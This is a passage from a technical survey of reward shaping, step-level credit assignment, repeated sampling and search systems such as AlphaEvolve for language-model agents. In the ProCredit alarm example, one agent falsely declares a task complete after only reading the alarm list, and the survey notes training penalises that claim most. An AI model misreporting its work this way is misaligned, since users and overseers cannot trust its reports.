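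Ng, Harada and Russell gave this idea a general form in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Every state s of the task has a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its ordinary reward r becomes

r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This version applies when training counts later rewards as fully as earlier ones. Over a whole attempt, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If R is the sum of the ordinary rewards, the total is

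R + Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Splitting a step into ten or going in circles can't raise this total. All attempts at a task begin in the same state, and the 1999 theorem requires a potential of zero in every state where an attempt ends. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every attempt by the same amount. The policy (way of choosing actions) that earned the most before still earns the most, even if the potentials are badly chosen, but the agent gets feedback on good and bad moves earlier.

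But shaping with this guarantee doesn't help GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because their total rewards are still equal. Two methods from 2026 keep the potential of the final state in the total, so failed attempts that got further score higher. However, these methods preserve the best policy only under an extra condition.

### Running the acceptance checks early

Many agent tasks come with a program that decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, ran its checks after every turn, meaning each round in which the agent issues commands and reads the results. Their potential is the share of checks that pass, and the score for an attempt is

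S = R + c(Φ_T − Φ₀)

Here R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Φ₀ and Φ_T are the shares at the start and the end, and c is 0.5.

In the paper's example, an agent must set a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, Gym and Work. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it sets the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but leaves Work on. In attempt C, it makes all three changes. With outcome reward, A and B score 0 and C scores 1. With ProCredit, A scores 0, B scores 0.33 and C scores 1.5.

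ProCredit also gives each turn its own credit, based on the reward the agent earned from that turn onwards. In attempt B, setting the wake-up alarm gets an advantage of −0.69, switching off Gym gets −0.85, and the false claim to have finished gets −1.02. All three are negative because attempt C did much better, but training discourages the useful turns less than the false claim.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. On 168 new tasks, the smallest model completed 18% before training, 66% after ordinary GRPO, which rewards only outcomes, and 72% after ProCredit. GRPO thus achieved about nine tenths of ProCredit's improvement. ProCredit beat the best outcome-only method by 4.1 percentage points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest. On another 417 tasks,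 some with apps absent from training, it led by 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points.

They say the lead shrinks because larger models fail less often, which leaves less for partial progress to add. If so, the lead should grow again on tasks that are hard for large models, but they haven't tested this. They also report gains of 2.4 to 3.6 points over GRPO on a second benchmark, ToolSandbox. ToolSandbox had only 21 test tasks, so these gains amount to less than one task on average.

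One comparison used the same scores S but gave every turn in an attempt equal credit. The scores still distinguished failed attempts that made partial progress from those that made none, yet on the 168 tasks this version did slightly worse than GRPO with the smallest model and only one or two points better with the others. Rewarding partial progress helped little unless the procedure also identified which turn had made the progress.

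The failed groups contained usable information, since in 55% of the smallest model's groups without a success, some attempts got measurably further than others. But the models could already complete some AppWorld tasks before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that a model can never complete.

A small detail, such as discounting later rewards, can undo the benefit. Many procedures apply such a discount, for example 5% per turn. Early turns then earn less in a long attempt than in a short one, so the agent learns to finish sooner. When Ma and colleagues added this discount to ProCredit, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 68% of tasks instead of 78%, below the 73% it reached with plain GRPO. On the hardest tasks, it took 24 turns instead of 31 and succeeded half as often.

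Keeping the final potential also has a drawback. Under ProCredit, a success always scores at least one point more than a failure, and if some policy can complete the task every time, the policies with the highest average score are exactly the ones that always succeed. When no policy can do that, a strategy that succeeds less often may have a higher average score. Suppose a bold strategy succeeds 30% of the time and passes no checks when it fails, while a cautious one succeeds 20% of the time and passes 80% of the checks when it fails. With c = 0.5, the bold strategy averages 0.45 and the cautious one 0.62, so training would favour the cautious strategy.

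### Points along a known solution

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use a worked solution to reward partial progress on mathematical arguments. They list the solution's intermediate results, which they call reasoning points, split each new attempt into segments, and reward each segment for the new points it reaches.

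A model gets credit for reaching a point by any route, so a lemma counts even if the model's proof differs from the reference. An attempt that finds the final answer gets credit for every point, including those it skipped. Otherwise, an attempt that reached most of the points and then failed could score higher than one that found a shorter way to the answer.

Fu and colleagues also calculated how quickly outcome reward weakens as tasks get longer. An update has a useful part, its average over all the attempts the model might make, and a random part, its standard deviation. Suppose the model gets each of n points right with probability p, independently. Only complete successes contribute under outcome reward, so the average shrinks roughly as pⁿ. The standard deviation shrinks more slowly, roughly as p^(n/2), and the ratio of the two is proportional to

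pⁿ / p^(n/2) = p^(n/2)

For twenty points at 50% each, the ratio of the useful part to the random part is about one in a thousand. Averaging over N attempts multiplies this ratio by √N, so the two parts match after about a million attempts. The chained-steps rule also gives about a million attempts for a single success. With credit for each segment, the ratio stays roughly constant as tasks get longer if each point depends on the one before, and grows in proportion to √n if the points are independent.

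Fu and colleagues found the predicted pattern on artificial tasks, including generated mathematics problems whose length they could control. A Gemini model judged which points each attempt had reached. The table shows success rates for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens under each reward.

| Reward during training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
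| None (before training) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Correct final answer | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Points reached, credited to the whole attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding logical correctness was much worse than rewarding only the final answer (outcome reward), and on longer problems it was no better. So more frequent rewards don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Crediting points to segments helped most where outcome reward had almost stopped working, but did slightly worse than outcome reward on the shortest problems.

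Fu and colleagues tested whether their points measured real progress by giving a model longer and longer beginnings of a reference solution and recording how often it could finish. A good judge's point count should rise with that success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 when the Gemini judge used their best instructions, compared with 0.77 when it used a standard scoring guide.

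Fu and colleagues ran the test most relevant to the two accounts, using hard mathematics problems and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The model solved 0.4% of the problems when it could write 8,000 tokens and none when it could write 4,000. They trained it at the 4,000-token limit, where all the reward came from intermediate points, and then let it write up to 16,000 tokens. It beat the best competing method, which starts the model partway through a reference solution, and a copy trained with point matching at 8,000 tokens, which had learned to guess an answer early and stop.

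The model got better at whole problems by practising parts of them. Trial and error on whole tasks can't explain this improvement, because the model never reached a solution during training. But the reference solutions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, and nobody has such a solution for an open problem.

The advantage also nearly disappeared on another set of mathematics problems. A model trained with point matching solved 45.9% of the test problems on a single attempt, compared with 44.1% for a model trained with GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, the point-matching model scored 53.5% and the GRPO model scored 56.0%.

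### Estimating progress from outcomes

Without a checklist or a worked solution, a training procedure has to estimate progress from outcomes. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary critics do this. From the same point in an attempt, they sampled several actions and continued from each one several times to see which worked best. The critic ranked the actions correctly less often the further the decision was from the end of the attempt, and its rankings for the earliest decisions were close to chance.

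Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to make a second prediction, the probability pₜ that the attempt will succeed from step t. An action earns credit for the change

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

and for later changes, which count for progressively less. The procedure gives this credit little weight unless the critic's recent predictions were better than simply guessing the average success rate every time.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) offer some theoretical support for rewarding changes in the expected result. They proved that an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation, can serve as an optimal step reward. Rewarding the expected result itself can lead to worse policies. For example, a model that received 0.9 for each step taken from a position with a 90% chance of success might get more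 reward by never finishing.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SCALE completed 97.4% of the household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, 66.5% of the tasks in ScienceWorld, and 83.8% of the purchases in the simulated online shop WebShop. The best competing methods reached 94.5%, 64.3% and 79.7%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCALE led by 1.5 to 2 points. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it led by 4.5 points on the tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4 but trailed by 1.3 on another, AppWorld.

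On the two tool-use benchmarks, predicting success seems to account for only about half of SCALE's lead over PPO, the method it extends. Without its success predictor, SCALE still scored 43% and 40%, compared with 36% and 27% for PPO.

*BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) pools experience from different tasks. It treats picking up a remote control in one task and a CD in another as the same move if each is the object its task asks for. Hand-written rules for each environment translate the agent's history into a stage of progress and its action into a function, such as acquiring the target. BLPO then keeps a running record of which functions tend to lead to success from each stage.

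A useful step can therefore earn credit in an attempt that fails. In one WebShop attempt, the agent selected the requested size of blanket but failed the task. Comparisons within that task gave the selection negative credit, but experience with shirt sizes and shoe colours made the credit positive.

BLPO completed 74.0% of WebShop tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 79.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model. HGPO, which compares attempts at the same task that have similar histories, completed 71.5% and 78.5%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, BLPO beat the best competitor by 1.4 and 0.8 points. When Chen and colleagues restricted BLPO's record to experience from the same task, the smaller model's WebShop completion rate fell from 74.0% to 67.0%, although its partial score barely changed. Experience from other tasks therefore helped the model finish, as would be expected if skill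 accumulates.

The differences among these methods are too small to rank them. Liu's and Chen's comparisons both include GiGPO, an earlier method that credits individual steps. With the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GiGPO completed 72.8% of tasks in Liu's comparison and 77.6% in Chen's. That gap is larger than either new method's lead over its best competitor. The advantage over plain GRPO, which completed 66.1% in both comparisons, is much clearer, but it depends on the setting. In Ma's AppWorld tests, GiGPO did worse than GRPO with all three models, mostly because it discounted later rewards.

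### Whether learning requires step rewards

Jia and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover step rewards from outcomes alone. In their method, a program takes recorded attempts, each with only a total score, and looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every action in every state, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. Similarly, a shopper with enough receipts showing only the items and the total could work out the price of each item.

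Once the program has found a rule, it can use it to predict the average total of a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this prediction is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, and |𝓡| the number of candidate rules. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy would do. If C stays the same, a task twice as long needs about eight times as many recorded attempts to reach the same accuracy. That growth is steep, but far slower than the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues calculated for outcome reward.

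The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent samples and that the true rule is among the candidates. It is useful only if C is reasonably small, where C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts do.

Suppose each of a task's twenty steps succeeds half the time in the recorded attempts, and a new policy always gets every step right. If the total reward is the number of correct steps, and mistakes don't affect later steps, C is 2. If only complete success is rewarded, the state has to include whether every step so far has been correct. Only about one in a million recorded attempts gets all twenty steps right, so C is about a million, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing without an enormous number of attempts.

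Outcome rewards may therefore be enough when a model's attempts already contain most of the steps it needs. This fits the large gains from plain GRPO on AppWorld. Jia and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's R1, which learned directly from outcomes, as one reason to doubt that step rewards are essential. But their theorem concerns attempts already collected, while the models in the ProCredit and point matching experiments kept making new attempts as they learned. Rewarding a model for the first ten stages of a task can make it reach the tenth more often, which gives it more chances to practise the eleventh.

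## What repeated independent attempts can and cannot achieve

After training, a user can run a model many times on the same problem and keep any attempt that works. Since the model learns nothing between attempts, this is pure trial and error on whole tasks.

### From one attempt to ten thousand

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in school and competition mathematics, Lean proofs and programming contests. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves (pass@k averaged over problems). On every task, coverage rose steadily with the number of attempts and eventually passed what GPT-4o, a stronger model, achieved in one attempt.

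The most practical test was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

Small models sometimes gained even more. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are often small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues checked for luck only with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems. They read 105 of its successful solutions and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. On the programming contests, where luck helps much less, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

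### Why an average success rate can't predict coverage

Suppose a model's success rate averages 1% across 100 problems. The table shows the expected number of problems it solves under four sets of success rates with that average.

| Success rates | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts | 230 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 problems at 1% | 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 problems at 10%, 90 at zero | 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
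| 1 problem at 90%, 9 at 1%, 90 at 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 11 | 67 |
| 1 problem at 100%, 99 at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four models would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, so a user can't tell from the score whether repetition will help. The first row is the best case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that coverage after n attempts at an average success rate s is at most 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and that any spread in the success rates lowers coverage. With a wide spread, many of the successes are on problems the model has already solved.

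The spread also explains a puzzle in Brown's results. Coverage often followed a power law in the number of attempts k:

−log(coverage) ≈ ak⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. But for a single problem with success rate p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law.

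Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined Brown's records of Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law. After k attempts, a model has usually solved the problems whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k but not those well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with rates below 1/k.

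If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, k independent attempts at each problem leave 1/(k + 1) of the problems unsolved. So 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, which gives the same average, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2%.

Suppose the density of problems at a low success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. The share of problems with success rates below 1/k is then proportional to k⁻ᵇ, which gives the power law. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b is 1 and sixteen times as many if b is 1/4. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law implies a density of this shape near zero. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

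Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports a similar levelling off for GPT-5, which was run 32 times on 290 very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of the problems, two runs solved 35%, and 32 runs solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. If every problem had had a 29% chance of being solved on each run, two runs would have solved 50% and 32 runs practically all of them.

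The researcher then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. All 1,000 attempts failed, so its average success rate on those problems is probably below 0.3%, though it may not be zero. By the chained-steps rule, a model that succeeds half the time at each of ten steps solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, and it needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of solving it once. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach.

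*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why adding problems to a test can't make up for too few attempts at each. Averaged over problems, pass@2 equals twice the average of p minus the average of p². Pass@k depends on the averages of all powers of p up to pᵏ. A test with n attempts per problem reveals these averages only up to pⁿ, however many problems it includes. With one attempt per problem, it reveals only the average of p, which is the same in every row of the table.

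Forecasting coverage beyond the number of attempts made therefore requires an assumption about how success rates are spread across problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also make more attempts on the hardest problems, because these determine coverage at large k. With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts came much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. The method is useful when real success rates resemble the assumed curve, but limited data can't confirm that they do at the very low rates that matter most.

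### Finding the right answer among the attempts

When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem on MATH from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But a user who had to submit one answer per problem would hardly have benefited. Across the three methods they tested for selecting an answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

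One of these methods was a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%. A vote over thousands of attempts would almost always be wrong, making it less accurate than a single attempt. Bay and Yearick point out that voting can only solve problems on which the model's most common answer is right. A few dozen attempts are usually enough to identify the most common answer.

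Repeated attempts can include a correct answer too rarely for a method based on agreement to select it. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models had to point to the correct place on a computer screen. Perfect selection from eight attempts would have improved their accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points, but choosing the most central of the eight points changed it by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When the model's default answer was wrong and at least one of the eight attempts was correct, often only one or two were.

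Agents often produce changed files or long reports. A simple vote can't choose between these, so another model may have to judge them. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on long tasks such as web research and programming. More attempts raised pass@k, but the agents' ability to choose a correct attempt lagged behind. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) found a similar gap on software repair and tool use.

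Later results are more encouraging when the number of attempts is small. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), running three to five agents in parallel and letting the same model choose among their results raised accuracy on all six benchmarks. With three attempts on part of BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model's choices produced about 70% of the improvement that perfect choices would have. Choosing among three attempts when one or two are good is much easier than finding one good attempt among thousands.

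Such judgements can be close, however. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 terminal tasks on which some of five attempts succeeded and others failed. A judging model often gave nearly equal scores to attempts at the same task, with a median gap of 0.049. A judge can still rank attempts correctly when the gaps are small, but a little noise in its scores would reverse many of the rankings.

With a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, a user can keep trying until one passes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The first accepted answer is then right with probability

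p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, the first accepted answer is right 99% of the time when p is 50%, about half the time when p is 1%, and 9% of the time when p is 0.1%.

When successes are rare, f must be at most about p/9 for 90% of accepted answers to be right. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task, the verifier can accept at most about one in nine million wrong answers. Patel's million copies would therefore need a verifier that reliable as well as a great deal of computing.

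Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem in programming by taking programs that passed the original tests of the HumanEval benchmark and running a much larger set of hidden tests on them. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones.

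The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy problems early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones, where correct programs are rare. Suppose a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Accepting a program is then worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being correct. At that ratio, the best stopping point for all four models in one comparison was five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free.

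Verifiers can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same program. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the official tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Wrong rejections usually do less harm than wrong acceptances, because a user can try again. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer, more attempts won't help.

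A proof checker such as Lean accepts only correct solutions, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. This makes formal proof one of the best uses for repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires Lean proofs within a fixed budget.

### More attempts or a better model

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. A cheap model can therefore be the better choice even if it usually fails. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices.

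| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The cheap model fixed the most bugs for less than a third of the cost of either alternative. But a bug counts as fixed in this comparison if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests and would have to examine the attempts to find one that works.

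Repeated attempts with a cheap model save money only if checking them is also cheap. If each attempt costs c to generate and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is (c + v)/p. Suppose a cheap model costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while a better one costs a dollar and succeeds half the time. With free checking, a success costs $1 from the cheap model and $2 from the better one. If an expert charges $10 to check each attempt, a success costs $1,001 from the cheap model and $22 from the better one.

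Whether to use a smaller model with more attempts or a larger one with fewer also depends on the task. With the same amount of computing, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on school mathematics, competition mathematics and Lean proofs, but the larger model was almost always more efficient on programming contests. When the verifier is imperfect, a weak model may never match a stronger one, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs the verifier accepted were wrong.

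Repeated attempts can make up for a small difference between models. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version, also scored 38%. One of the ten runs also solved a problem that no model had solved before.

But a better model can quickly solve problems that many runs of earlier models have missed. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in a single run. Earlier models had collectively solved 13 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those plus four that no model had solved before.

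Access to new information can also help more than repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

Epoch AI estimated that all the models it had tested would together solve less than 70% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, even with unlimited attempts. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

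Better models probably account for much of that difference, but the two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and scores rose for every model. The 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in only 10%. Some of the problems that GPT-5 seemed unable to solve may therefore have had a wrong answer in the key, and the test would have marked every correct solution to them as a failure.

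## Breaking a task into parts and keeping partial results

A user who runs a model many times and keeps only the complete successes throws away whatever the failed attempts got right. Software around the model can save some of that work, even if the model learns nothing from it. The software can settle each step before starting the next, keep a pool of scored candidates and improve the best ones, or store proved results for later attempts. Any of these can serve as the ledge in Tao's picture, provided there is a way to identify which pieces are worth keeping.

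### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In experiments from 2025, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

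Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the positions of the disks and a strategy. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

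A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake, because the probabilities of getting each move right multiply. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled the model's answers for each move until one answer led every other by a set margin of k votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Since the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The same is true of every such pair of sequences, so

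chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting all s moves right is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives the following results.

| Wrong votes | Smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of finishing | Chance of finishing with that lead | Votes per move, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
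| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 95.9% | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If 1% of votes are wrong, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long.

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They also discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

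The formula assumes that votes are independent, and a few moves showed why this matters. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at one end of the stack and some at the other, so their votes were counted separately, and the right answer won. If more than half the votes on a single move had gone to the same wrong answer, requiring a larger lead would have made the wrong decision more certain, and every later call would have started from the wrong position.

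The steps also have to be small. If each call makes m moves, all of them are right with probability pᵐ, and the votes agree less often as m grows. By Meyerson's formula, a model with a 1% error rate per move that made 1,000 moves per call would need more than ten thousand times as much computing as one that made a single move per call.

The method depends mainly on already knowing how to break the task into steps. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test only whether a model could carry out a plan. The result is good evidence that a small error rate per step doesn't limit how long a task can be, but it doesn't show that a model can find the steps of an unfamiliar task. Voting could replace a verifier here because the model nearly always chose the right move, but on a hard lemma most votes may be wrong.

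### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, needs a program that can score any candidate solution, but it doesn't need to be given the steps in advance. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) illustrates a cycle with a program that trains an image classifier.

The user supplies a complete program, which may be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. AlphaEvolve then picks a program to improve from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In the example, the current program classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier one 79.6%. A language model proposes a larger network and a different training method, and writes these changes as edits to the code. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs and scores the new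 program, and stores it in the database if it looks promising. It then repeats the cycle.

To save computing, users can run easy tests on new programs first and run the tests that need more computing only on programs that pass. The system used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that produced many proposals and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones.

A database that kept only the best program could get stuck, because a program that scores slightly worse may be closer to a much better idea. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a variety of programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can do this by maintaining separate populations, called islands, or by considering features such as a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

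The model's weights don't change during a run. All the progress is stored in the database, and a later call can start from a program that an earlier call wrote. This is close to what Tao said the tools couldn't do, which was to keep partial progress and build on it.

AlphaEvolve works only with a graded score. If the evaluation function returned 1 for a finished solution and 0 for anything else, every program before the first success would score 0, and AlphaEvolve would be choosing at random which program to improve. The bound on gaps between primes can guide a search because it can be lowered in steps, but the twin prime conjecture itself is only proved or unproved.

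Many problems do have a graded score, especially those where the goal is to find the largest, smallest or fastest object of some kind. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 such problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on Volker Strassen's 1969 method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's software.

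AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from small models and did no better with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with better models. This may be partly because its prompts contain more information about earlier results, but it also differs from FunSearch in several other ways.

### Training a model on the problem it is trying to solve

AlphaEvolve improves its candidate solutions but doesn't change the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which keeps a store of past solutions and also trains the model with reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. The model was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, 25,600 in total, and costs about $500.

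To choose where an attempt starts, TTT-Discover gives every stored solution s the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best result so far from an attempt that started at s, and P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store. T is the number of times the system has started from any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has started from s or its descendants, and c is a constant. The first term favours solutions that have already led to good results, and the second favours those the system has rarely started from.

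The training also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is designed to raise the average reward. Discovery requires only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover weights an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR). The larger β is, the more the best attempts dominate the update.

One experiment separated the effect of keeping solutions from the effect of changing the weights. The task was to write a fast graphics-chip program for an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The experiment compared four versions, each with the same number of attempts.

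| What later attempts could build on | Running time of the best program, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,352 |
| Changed weights only | 5,274 |
| Past solutions only | 2,061 |
| Past solutions and changed weights | 1,203 |

The fastest human program took 1,371 microseconds. The best program from 25,600 independent attempts was far slower, and so was the best one from training the model while starting every attempt from scratch. Keeping past solutions made the best program 2.6 times as fast, and also training the model made it another 1.7 times as fast. The gain from training depended on the objective. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept past solutions but trained the model to raise its average reward, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, hardly faster than with no training.

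This is the clearest evidence in the debate that one system can fail by trial and error and succeed by accumulation on the same problem. But it covers only one problem, with one reported result for each version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

The results in mathematics are less clear-cut. Erdős's minimum overlap problem asks how evenly the differences between two sets of whole numbers can be spread out. Mathematicians measure progress by how far they can lower the upper bound on a constant.

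| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 |
| 25,600 independent attempts with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 |

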